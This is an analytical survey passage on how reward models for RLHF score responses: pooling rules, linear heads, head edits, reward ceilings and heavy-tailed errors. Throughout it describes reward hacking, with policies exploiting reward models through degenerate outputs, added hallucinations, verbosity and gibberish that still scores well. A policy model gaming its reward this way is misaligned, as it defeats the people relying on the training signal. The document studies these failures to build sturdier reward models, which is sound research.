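*Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared four readouts in reward models trained from LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF. Reading the last text token gave the highest accuracy throughout training, and max pooling gave the lowest. Reading the EOS token, one position later, was clearly worse than reading the last text token. Both positions can draw on the whole response, so access to information can't explain that gap. Cheng and colleagues suspect that LLaMA hadn't learned a useful hidden state for the EOS token in pretraining, and that fewer than 200,000 preference pairs weren't enough for it to learn one. If this plausible explanation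 is right, a position's poor result may reflect an unfamiliar token more than a bad pooling rule. The results are specific to a 2023 base model, and the ranking doesn't hold consistently in later models.

In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) come close to the matched test of last-token and mean pooling needed to study the effect of endings. They trained reward models from Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset covering many tasks and languages. For each base model, one baseline reads the last token and another averages the hidden states. Both use the same data, loss and kind of head, a small multilayer network.

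AdaJudge itself uses three pooling branches: the last response token, the mean over the response, and attention pooling over the prompt and response together. Each branch has its own head and produces its own score. A small network called the router takes the three pooled vectors and the average hidden state of the prompt, and outputs three weights that add up to one. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = \pi_L s_L + \pi_M s_M + \pi_A s_A$$

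where $s_L$, $s_M$ and $s_A$ are the scores of the last-token, mean and attention branches, and the $\pi$s are the router's weights. A penalty in training discourages the router from putting all the weight on one branch. AdaJudge also adds two or three small Transformer blocks between the base model and the pooling, which Miao and colleagues call refinement.

The router may give a policy another way to exploit the reward model. Three of the router's four inputs depend on the response, although Miao and colleagues present it as choosing a strategy to suit the prompt. A policy could therefore raise its reward without improving any branch's score, by writing text that shifts weight to the branch that scores it highest. No experiment in the paper tests this.

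The table gives accuracy in per cent. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the correct response is the plainer one.

| Base model | Readout | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Last token | 79.1 | 34.7 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Mean | 79.4 | 29.4 | 54.7 | 55.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | AdaJudge | 92.2 | 21.1 | 59.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Last token | 93.6 | 35.0 | 67.6 | 62.3 |
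| Qwen3-4B | Mean | 91.5 | 41.4 | 69.4 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | AdaJudge | 91.9 | 43.7 | 70.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Last token | 93.1 | 34.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mean | 86.0 | 43.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | AdaJudge | 93.5 | 43.0 | 71.1 | 66.0 |

On RM-Bench, last-token pooling beats mean pooling with Phi-3.5, loses with Qwen3-4B and ties with Qwen3-8B. With Qwen3-8B, mean pooling does 8.8 points better on the hard comparisons and 7.1 points worse on the easy ones, so its score depends less on elaborate style. The mean-pooled score depends more on style with Phi-3.5. JudgeBench does little to separate the two methods, since the gap for Qwen3-8B is a single pair out of 350. The paper reports no spread over training seeds, so some of the smaller differences could be luck.

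Miao and colleagues explain the results by arguing that last-token pooling suits maths, where a final answer may be decisive, and mean pooling suits safety, where the evidence is spread over the response. Only Qwen3-8B fits this explanation in both domains, with mean pooling ahead on safety (82.6% to 79.9%) and last-token pooling barely ahead on maths (66.6% to 66.0%). With Phi-3.5, last-token pooling is ahead on safety too (70.8% to 64.4%). With Qwen3-4B, mean pooling is slightly ahead on maths.

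The ablations fit the account even less well. Miao and colleagues compared the readouts again using Qwen3-4B with the refinement blocks. On safety, last-token pooling scored 84.7% and mean pooling 77.0%, whereas in the baselines last-token pooling had scored 80.8% and mean pooling 85.8%. On maths, mean pooling scored higher, at 68.0% to 65.0%. They suggest that refinement spreads local evidence about reasoning across the sequence, which might explain the maths result but not the safety one. The complete model's router also gives mean pooling more weight on safety prompts than on others, although mean pooling was the worst of the three single readouts on safety. Branches trained together may behave differently from branches trained alone, but if so, the router's weights are poor evidence about which pooling rule suits which task.

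The baseline that averages also includes the prompt in its average, unlike AdaJudge's mean branch, and this could make its scores depend on response length. With a linear head, if 100 prompt tokens each scored 0 and every response token scored 1, a 100-token response would get 0.5 and a 300-token response 0.75, even though their tokens are equally good. Masking out the prompt removes this effect. The baselines' nonlinear head makes the arithmetic inexact, but the prompt's share of the average still shrinks as the response grows.

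AdaJudge has the best overall score with every base model, but adaptive pooling may not account for most of the improvement. Without refinement, the Qwen3-4B version scored 69.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 69.4% for the plain mean-pooling baseline. It scored lower than that baseline on JudgeBench (62.6% against 64.0%) and on hard comparisons, where the correct response is plainer than the wrong one (39.6% against 41.4%). With Phi-3.5, the complete AdaJudge model improved on the last-token baseline overall, but its accuracy on hard comparisons fell from 34.7% to 21.1%, meaning it scored the wrong response higher almost four times out of five. Training a policy on this model would therefore reward elaborate responses more than training on the baseline, even though the baseline is less accurate overall.

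Studies of other tasks don't find a consistent winner either. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) used Qwen2.5-14B to classify banking queries, and averaging reached 85.4% accuracy against 34.5% for the last token. The last token did better on next-token prediction, by 91.0% to 53.9%, which is unsurprising because language models' hidden states are trained for that task. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), averaging over a step's tokens located the faulty step in 39.15% of failed agent runs on one benchmark, compared with 29.10% for the step's last token. The gap almost closes when training adapts the model to the pooling method. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on two datasets with four seeds each, and the two methods differed by at most about 0.015 in F1, with a different winner on each dataset. A learnable token placed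 before the text failed almost completely, as expected, because causal attention prevents it from attending to the text that follows.

A fair comparison needs a separate training run for each pooling rule. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) fitted a linear score to last-token hidden states, then applied it to every token and took the maximum. Accuracy fell, but the paper rightly attributes this to the score not transferring to other positions and doesn't conclude that max pooling would be worse if the score were trained with it.

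### Several responses in one context

*You Only Judge Once* compares pooling rules in a reward model that takes the prompt and all $N$ candidate responses as one sequence, with a special token between responses, and scores each response in a single pass. The model starts from Molmo2-4B, which handles images and video as well as text. Training uses a cross-entropy loss to raise the probability of the best response among the $N$. This loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss when $N=2$.

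Pooling made almost no difference here. Averaged over six benchmarks, reading each response's last token gave 64.8% and averaging its tokens gave 64.6%. One of the benchmarks has only 240 examples, so a single example changes its score by 0.4 points. Combining the first and last tokens was slightly worse (62.7% to 63.4%, depending on how they were combined). The choice of head mattered about as little, with 64.0% for a linear layer and 64.8% for the best two-layer network. The exception was the tanh activation function, which lowered the average to 60.5%.

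The shared context had a larger effect, at least with one base model. On the same 73,000 training examples, scoring responses jointly gave an average of 64.8%, compared with 54.0% for scoring them separately. With Qwen3-VL-4B the averages were closer, at 65.1% and 63.0%, and separate scoring did better on all three image benchmarks that compare two responses. Joint scoring did better where the model had to pick the best of four responses (58.8% to 49.6% on images and 47.5% to 40.6% on video).

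Causal attention lets the model compare later responses with earlier ones, but not the reverse. This comparison is useful because if two answers disagree about the number of people in a photo, the disagreement shows where to check. The first response's hidden states can't depend on the others, so its score stays the same whatever follows. With two responses this is harmless, because the second score can reflect the whole comparison. But with four, the difference between the first two scores is fixed before the third response begins. If the third exposes a mistake in the second, the model can raise the third score but can't lower the second relative to the first. *You Only Judge Once* shuffles the responses in training to prevent position bias, but whichever response comes first is still scored without information about the rest. Scoring the same four responses in every order would show how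 much this matters.

Joint scoring could also let one response affect the scores of the others. This matters in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An early response would benefit from lowering the later responses' scores, just as it would from raising its own. This is also a deduction, and the paper's training runs don't isolate the effect.

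*You Only Judge Once* trained Molmo2-4B with GRPO using both joint-scoring and separate-scoring reward models, and reward hacking occurred with separate scoring. Of the four such runs, one ended with a policy that answered everything with repeated exclamation marks, and another raised the hallucination rate from 39.6% to 52.1%. The most stable of the four reached a 55.8% win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images. With joint scoring, the policy's win rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

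The paper attributes the difference to the comparative scores and describes the optimisation setup as the same, but the settings it lists differ. The joint run used a KL coefficient of 0.05 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Three of the separate runs, including both that hacked the reward, used 0.02 and $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so they had a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The fourth used a much stronger penalty of 0.5 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which reduced hallucinations to 38.5% but left WildVision at 53.4%. The separate reward model was probably also less accurate, given the accuracy gap with this base model on the smaller training set. Joint scoring may well resist hacking better, but a weaker KL penalty and a worse reward model could produce the same pattern.

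### Optimising against pooled scores

The closest thing to a test of pooling under optimisation is the best-of-$n$ experiment in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025). The paper builds a safety reward from the hidden states of Llama 2 7B itself, with one linear classifier per layer and learned weights to combine them. It uses this reward to select among the model's responses to harmful prompts, taking hidden states either from the last token or averaged over tokens. Two other models, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, measure the share of unsafe responses.

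On Salad-Bench, a set of safety prompts, Llama Guard 2 classified 35.2% of responses as unsafe without selection, 17.7% with last-token selection, and 43.4% with selection by the averaged score. MD-Judge classified 68.3% as unsafe without selection, 43.4% with the last token, and 77.3% with the average. Across four prompt sets and two judges, averaging did worse than the last token in seven of eight comparisons, and in three of them it also did worse than no selection.

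A useless reward would leave the share roughly unchanged, so on Salad-Bench the averaged score apparently favoured unsafe responses. Deng and colleagues speculate that averaging brings in too much irrelevant information. Dilution could explain the result if harmful answers consist mostly of innocuous tokens, but they don't examine the token scores or the lengths of the selected responses. The test may also understate how well averaging can work, because the classifiers read hidden states that the language model had learned for predicting text. Fine-tuning a whole reward model would adapt the hidden states to the average.

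A weighted average can hold up under the same kind of selection. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computes a reward $r_t$ and a gate $g_t$ for each token. Both are linear functions of the token's hidden states from all layers, but the gate also passes through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The final score is $\sum_t g_t r_t / \sum_t g_t$. Bounding the gate makes it harder for one token to dominate than with attention pooling. If 99 other tokens have gates of 0.5, a token with the maximum gate of 1 gets about 2% of the weight. It gets half only if the other gates average about 0.01.

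On competition maths problems from the MATH dataset, Ministral 8B answered 51.0% correctly with one sample. Using the gated average to choose among 4 samples raised this to 57.8%, and choosing among 64 raised it to 62.8%. Starling-7B, a general reward model, gave 53.8% with 4 samples but 47.0% with 64, which is worse than no selection. The training data could explain much of the difference, because Guo and colleagues trained their model on labelled Ministral 8B solutions to MATH problems. A 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on such solutions reached 57.2% with 64 samples, and its accuracy didn't decline with more samples either.

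In reinforcement learning, the policy may not optimise the same pooled score that the reward model learned. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024) trains a reward model on the average of its token rewards but then gives PPO the individual token rewards. Without discounting, PPO maximises their sum. A response with 100 tokens at 0.1 has a higher average than one with 200 tokens at 0.06 but a lower sum (10 against 12), so the policy would learn to prefer the response that the reward model ranked lower. Yang and colleagues avoid this in one of their training objectives by drawing a token position at random from each response, which makes the policy optimise the average.

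None of these studies trains a policy against reward models that differ only in how they pool hidden states, and such a study may not exist yet. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) did train policies on the average, product, maximum and minimum of step scores, but those rules combine finished scores rather than hidden states. Accuracy can't show which pooling rule is easiest to exploit, because text that raises every score can leave the ranking unchanged, as with the suffixes that *reWordBench* would miss. In the dilution example, ten filler tokens at +1 would raise the flawed response from 0 to 0.5, still below the correct one, which would rise from 0.4 to 0.7.

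## The scalar head that converts a hidden state into a number

With any pooling rule, the usual scalar head maps the pooled vector $h$, normally the last token's hidden state, to the score $w \cdot h + b$. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt would not change the loss. Scores for different prompts therefore have no common zero point, and a score of 3 can mean a good answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another.

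The loss sets no upper limit on scores. Widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses from 3 points to 6 cuts the loss from 0.049 to 0.0025. Once the model ranks all its training pairs correctly, doubling the head's weights $w$ doubles every gap and lowers the loss further. In most current models, a normalisation layer limits the length of the hidden state $h$, so there is a highest possible score, but minimising the loss doesn't require the best responses to score near it.

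The head is also linear, so each feature adds to the score separately. If a change to a response moves its hidden state by $\delta$, the score changes by $w \cdot \delta$, whatever else the hidden state contains. If a confident tone moves the hidden state by the same $\delta$ in a correct answer and a wrong one, both answers gain the same number of points. The head can't prevent this by itself, but the layers before it can, because they are nonlinear and can represent confidence differently when the answer is wrong.

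### Why distant pairs dominate training

Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, where the subscript $w$ stands for "winner" and has nothing to do with the weights. The gap between their scores is $\Delta r = w \cdot (h_w - h_l)$. The loss has slope $-(1-\sigma(\Delta r))$ in $\Delta r$, and $\Delta r$ has slope $h_w - h_l$ in $w$, so the gradient on the head is their product:

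$$\nabla_w L = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta r)\big)(h_w - h_l)$$

The gradient that a preference pair produces on the head's weights has size $1-\sigma(\Delta r)$, the prediction error, times the distance between the two hidden states, where $\Delta r$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. If the model misranks a pair by 1 point and the hidden states are 1 unit apart, the gradient has size 0.73. If it ranks a pair correctly by 2 points but the hidden states are 10 units apart, the gradient has size 1.19, so the correctly ranked pair changes the head's weights more.

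The imbalance is greater in the scores. A gradient step on a pair with learning rate $\eta$ changes that pair's score gap by $\eta\,(1-\sigma(\Delta r))\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert^2$, which is $0.73\eta$ for the close pair and $11.9\eta$ for the distant one. Long training would reduce the imbalance, because the prediction error of a distant pair shrinks towards zero as its gap grows. But reward models often train for only one or two passes over the data.

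The formula is exact for the head. For the rest of the model, *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) derives only an upper bound on the gradient, which grows with the distance between the hidden states. The paper's measurements support this relationship, because among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient on the whole model grew steadily with distance. In RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and the smallest gradients, while chat and safety pairs were much farther apart. This makes sense because a refusal is worded very differently from an answer, while a correct program and a faulty one may differ by a single character.

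Their remedy, NormBT, first posted in December 2025, multiplies each pair's loss by $\mu / \lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$, where $\mu$ is a running average of the distances. The gradient on the head then depends on the prediction error and the direction of $h_w - h_l$, but not its length. Xie and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B reward models on two sets of 80,000 preference pairs, with and without the change. In the four comparisons, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points (5.3 on average), and overall accuracy rose by one to two points. Losses on distant pairs partly offset these gains. With Llama and the Skywork preference data, chat accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.8% and safety accuracy from 89.9% to 88.8%.

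Both versions use the same data, base model and head, so the difference comes from the new weighting or from random variation in training. Some of the gain may come from limiting very large updates. With Gemma and the first dataset, gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, raised reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 78.0%, about half of NormBT's improvement. Adding a normalisation layer before the head lowered accuracy to 73.2%.

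The distance bias seems to explain little of the preference for elaborate style. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, NormBT raised accuracy only from 29.5% to 32.5%, still far worse than guessing. In best-of-$n$ selection with up to about 400 responses per prompt, NormBT did help, as a larger reward model gave higher scores to the responses NormBT selected than to those the ordinary model selected. But the larger model was trained on the same collection of feedback, so the test could miss errors that both models learned from it.

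### Which features point the same way as the head

A feature is worth exploiting if it moves the hidden state in the direction of $w$, so one can look for exploitable features by measuring their angles to $w$. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) introduces a software library for this and applies it to two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Skywork-Reward has an ordinary scalar head, while ArmoRM predicts 19 separate qualities and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt.

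Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a running total, and the final total is the hidden state. Because the head is linear, the score is also an exact sum of one contribution per component:

$$r = w \cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell} \big( w \cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w \cdot \text{mlp}_\ell \big) + b$$

Here $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the vector that enters the first layer, and $\text{attn}_\ell$ and $\text{mlp}_\ell$ are the outputs of layer $\ell$'s attention and feed-forward parts. Nadaf applied $w$ to the running total after each layer. In Skywork-Reward, the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers, while in ArmoRM it did so at 64% to 78%, depending on the question category. Earlier layers may already contain the relevant information in a form not yet aligned with $w$.

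A component's contribution to the sum is a poor guide to how much the score depends on it. For one pair of responses in Skywork-Reward, the last feed-forward part contributed 5.6 points, but swapping its output between the two responses had almost no effect. Swapping the first feed-forward part's output changed the score by 30.3 points. Across components, the rank correlation between contribution and the effect of swapping averaged −0.26 in Skywork-Reward and −0.03 in ArmoRM. Nadaf tested only one pair per category, but the mismatch is large enough that contributions alone can't be used to find the source of an exploit.

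Nadaf estimated a direction for each of six concepts by comparing hidden states for contrasting texts. In Skywork-Reward, the agreement direction had a cosine of 0.34 with $w$, compared with 0.32 for verbosity and 0.29 for helpfulness. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so these alignments are strong. This suggests that agreeing with the user and writing at length could raise the reward as much as being helpful.

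The directions may not capture the concepts they are named after. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both have positive cosines (0.26 and 0.25), which suggests that all six directions share some component that the head rewards. Nadaf reports that adding a direction to the running total raised the score linearly, and takes this as strong evidence that the model represents the concept linearly. But the slopes are all about 2.9 times the cosines, as expected if the direction was added just before the head, where any direction would change the score linearly.

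In small probes with two or three pairs each, Skywork-Reward penalised sycophantic and longer responses, even though the agreement and verbosity directions point the same way as its head's weight vector. A real response changes many features at once, and a policy can reach only hidden states that some text produces.

### Editing the head

If the head gives weight to a harmful direction, one can subtract that direction from $w$. Nadaf proposed this as future work, and *HARVE* tested a version of it on eight reward models. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, contains 1,203 matched pairs in 13 categories, with 784 professional pairs from law, policy and compliance and 419 from general instruction following. In the professional pairs, the genuine and hacked responses are about the same length, and the hacked one has one kind of flaw, such as an invented court case, a missing part of a legal test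 or a missing caveat.

For each reward model, *HARVE* selects the three or four professional categories in which the model does worst on a small training split. In each category it takes the pairs that fool the model, averages the differences between hacked and genuine hidden states, and scales the result to length 1. The edit is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by these directions and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. The rest of the model stays the same.

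A two-dimensional example shows how it works. Let $w = (2, 1)$, and let the genuine response have hidden state $(1, 1)$ and the hacked one $(1.6, 0.2)$. Their scores are 3.0 and 3.4, so the hacked response wins. The difference between the states is $v = (0.6, -0.8)$, which already has length 1. Since $w \cdot v = 0.4$, the part of $w$ along $v$ is $0.4v = (0.24, -0.32)$. Subtracting it once ($\alpha = 1$) gives $w_{\text{new}} = (1.76, 1.32)$, and both responses score 3.08. At $\alpha = 1.25$ the new weights are $(1.7, 1.4)$, and the genuine response scores 3.1 while the hacked one scores 3.0.

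At strength 1, the hacking direction has no effect on the head's score, and above 1, moving along it lowers the score. All eight models ended up with strengths between 1.10 and 2.50, so the edited heads lower the score of any response that moves along the direction, including a genuine one that does so for good reason. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with changes in percentage points for code and maths. The last three columns come from RM-Bench's hard comparisons.

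| Reward model | Strength | Targeted categories | RM-Bench hard | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 | −7.0 | +3.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 59.6 → 59.5 | +12.3 | −1.5 |
| GRM Llama 3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 53.0 → 56.6 | +20.9 | −7.4 |
| Skywork Llama 3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 69.4 → 70.9 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 44.4 → 65.1 | +24.0 | +22.1 |
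| FsfairX Llama 3 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 50.5 → 54.4 | +6.7 | +1.4 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 54.7 → 61.2 | +12.4 | +6.2 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 62.7 → 63.8 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

*HARVE* reports average gains of 21.1 points on the targeted categories and 2.4 on RM-Bench in its text, but its results table averages to 24.0 and 5.3. Without RM-Mistral, the table's average gain on RM-Bench falls to 3.1. The text also says that all eight models improved on the categories the edit didn't target, but the table shows small declines for three. *HARVE* took RM-Bench performance into account when choosing the edit's strength, so the RM-Bench gains aren't a fully independent test.

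The losses in accuracy show that the hacking directions overlap with useful ones. In the GRM model, the edit raised accuracy on hard chat comparisons from 31.8% to 64.3% but lowered accuracy on maths from 36.2% to 28.9%. Directions learned from legal text evidently contain some information about whether a proof is correct, or at least some information this model had relied on to judge proofs.

*HARVE* also split each hacking direction into a part shared with general style and a remainder. Removing only the style part lowered accuracy on targeted categories by 0.8 points on average, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the full direction raised it by 16.7. The paper concludes that hacking arises from interacting features, but a linear head can't make features interact. A likelier explanation is that accuracy changes only when a pair's order flips, and removing either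 part alone didn't change the scores enough to flip many pairs.

The edit doesn't change the hidden states, so the gains mean that those states already contained enough information to rank many of the misranked pairs correctly. Part of the weakness is therefore in the head's weights. But the head learned those weights from preference data, and training the same linear head on other data might have produced weights closer to the edited ones. A fine-tuning baseline in the paper gained much less from the same pairs, but it used only 157 of them, mixed them with general preference data, and kept the head frozen, so it is weak evidence about what better data could achieve.

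All these results concern fixed pairs, and *HARVE* did not train a policy on an edited model. In the two-dimensional example, a third response with hidden state $(2, 0.2)$ would score 3.68 under the edited head, well above the genuine response's 3.1. Optimisation would find such a response if the policy could produce it. The edit removes only a few directions out of thousands, so many remain that the policy might exploit.

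### A head whose features can only add

A more radical change is to replace the linear head. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, compute the score as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} \theta_k \Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\ \Phi_k \ge 0$$

A small network computes the factors $\theta_k$ from the hidden state, and all responses share the weights $\Phi_k$. Both are random variables, and training pulls them towards distributions with many values near zero. If a factor's weight is almost zero, a policy gains almost no reward by raising that factor.

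With a linear head, a mistake can lower the score by activating a feature with a negative weight. Here no weight is negative, so a mistake can lower the score only by reducing a factor that would otherwise be high. The score can't fall below zero, but it still has no upper limit, and a policy can raise it by activating more factors.

Duan and colleagues compared the new head with an ordinary one, using Gemma 2B and 40,000 pairs. On RM-Bench's hard subset, the correlation between response length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Accuracy on that subset rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, while accuracy on the easy comparisons rose from 76.4% to 82.9%. The new head may therefore depend less on length without being much better at resisting other kinds of polish. On held-out pairs from the training collection, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 74.2%, though the gain was only 2.7 points with the stronger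 Gemma 2. Because the new head changes the sign constraint, the sparsity and the randomness together, these comparisons don't show which of the three helps.

They also trained two policies with PPO against an 8-billion-parameter version and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the starting models, but the starting models' averages don't match their individual results. Recalculated from those results, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. The first policy's accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA rose from 32.6% to 72.0%, which more likely reflects a better answer format than new knowledge. In the second comparison, a policy trained against what appears to be the unmodified reward model averaged 62.8%, slightly above the 62.3% for the policy trained with the new head. The best-of-$n$ results are more encouraging. Stronger selection lowered the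 quality of the ordinary model's choices, as measured by a separate reward model, but not that of the new head's choices.

### Putting a ceiling on the reward

One can transform the head's output before using it to train the policy, rather than change the head itself. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO on a public preference dataset and tried several transformations. The simplest replaces $r$ with $\min(r, c)$, so that raising a score above the ceiling $c$ adds no reward. Lower ceilings led to lower reward-model scores, but an AI judge rated the responses better. Raising the KL penalty had a similar effect.

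A fixed ceiling suits some prompts better than others, because scores for different prompts have no common zero. Fu and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt, written by the starting policy, and apply a sigmoid:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward is the sigmoid of the response's score minus the reference's score, which under the Bradley-Terry model is the probability that the response beats the reference. It rises fastest when the two scores are equal, which is roughly where training starts. Increasing the lead from 0 to 1 adds 0.231 to the reward, while increasing it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. Versions that didn't subtract the reference score did worse. If a prompt's scores centre on 5, for instance, the sigmoid without this subtraction is almost flat from the start of training.

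After one pass over the data, the policy trained on the centred sigmoid had a length-corrected win rate of 70.8% against the starting model, and the policy trained on raw scores had 0.1%. Rescaling scores to between 0 and 1 by their running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%. Clipping them to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave 0.0%, probably because the upper limit rises with the mean as the policy's scores rise. ODIN, a reward model with one head meant to absorb the effect of length and a second that supplies the reward, also gave 0.0%, and its policy's responses were four times as long as the starting model's.

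The near-zero results partly reflect a weak KL penalty of 0.005, so they exaggerate how badly raw scores would do with a stronger penalty. Fu and colleagues also found that the sigmoid did little to improve the best checkpoint. It mainly kept quality high for longer, which makes it easier to stop training before quality drops. With Qwen3 4B, neither method collapsed and the sigmoid's benefit was small.

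A sigmoid preserves the reward model's ranking of responses to the same prompt, including its mistakes, so best-of-$n$ selection picks the same response with or without it. It does change how much the policy gains by pushing a high score higher. Fu and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit comes from PPO's value function, which has trouble fitting very large rewards. Consistent with this, the sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no value function. Their theorem adds little support because it limits the variance of the return only to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is one million at their discount factor of $\gamma = 0.999$.

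A ceiling also hides real differences in quality. Suppose that two responses beat the reference by 5 and 6 points and that the second really is better. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, optimising the raw scores would multiply the odds of the better response over the other by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. With the sigmoid, the factor is only 1.04. Razin and colleagues proved that such a lack of score gaps can make a policy learn slowly even from an accurate reward model. The problem is worst where the reference response is poor, because nearly every decent answer then lands on the flat part of the curve. Updating the reference during training would restore the differences, but it would also let the ceiling rise again.

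### How extreme the errors can get

A ceiling on the score is most valuable when a few responses have very large errors, because the KL penalty may then fail to protect against them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this depends on the tail of the score distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score there is a policy that exceeds it with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

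Suppose that one in $t^2$ of the reference policy's responses scores above $t$, and a new policy makes these responses occur one in $t$ times. This raises the average score by about 1 or more. For $t = 1{,}000$, the responses go from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.006. For $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it is about 0.00001, for at least the same gain. If the share of responses above $t$ were instead $e^{-t}$, which is light-tailed, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 1 however large $t$ was.

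When the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, the theorem implies that some policies score arbitrarily high while being no better than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem doesn't show that training finds such policies. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty improves true quality without limit. Independence probably doesn't hold in practice, since errors such as a preference for length are related to what the response contains.

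The Starling 7B reward model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 short texts that a Llama 7B chat model generated, each starting from five random tokens. On random tokens alone, the scores of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia reward model also looked roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring sequences also found little worth exploiting. A policy that produced the best sequence it found 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13.35. Best-of-$n$ selection would need about 1.7 million samples per prompt to reach that divergence, and would surely raise the score far more.

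The extreme case in the theorem seems unlikely for these models near the starting policy. But we can learn little about one-in-a-billion responses from 16,000 samples, and a light tail on ordinary text doesn't rule out large errors elsewhere, since some reward models score gibberish above good answers. Ordinary reward hacking can also happen without heavy tails if many moderate errors point in the same direction.

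Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case if the bound applies to each response. Bounding only the average reward can make things worse. Once the average is near its limit, a policy does best by reducing its KL divergence. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it can do this and still keep the average high by producing a few extreme responses and leaving the rest unchanged.

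Another option is to change the penalty from KL to a Rényi divergence, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. KL averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of their average, so a rare response whose probability increases hugely counts for much more. In the example above, this divergence is about 0.69 for both values of $t$, so the policy can no longer lower the penalty by choosing rarer responses. Their guarantee covers tails that fall faster than the one in the example but more slowly than an exponential. In their experiments, which include artificially heavy-tailed rewards, the new penalty kept the reward better aligned with a separate quality score than KL did.

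### Similar heads, different weaknesses

Reward models with similar heads can have different weaknesses, which suggests that the form of the head does not determine what a policy can exploit. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for bad responses that score well under three leading reward models and found a different weakness in each. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron 70B still gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and its Nemotron 340B gave them to text without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the high-scoring response was worse than an ordinary one in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs, respectively.

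The responses found to fool one model rarely fooled another. There was some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This fits the view that a linear head leaves every model open to responses whose hidden states align with $w$, but that the data and the base model, rather than the head, determine which responses those are.

But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Bukharin and colleagues kept only responses on which a second reward model disagreed strongly with the target. That is a reasonable way to find errors, but it excludes weaknesses the two models share. When the target was Skywork or Nemotron 340B, the second model was Llama-Nemotron 70B itself, so responses found for those two targets were unlikely to fool it. The heads aren't identical either, because Nemotron 340B's has several outputs instead of one, as Nadaf notes.

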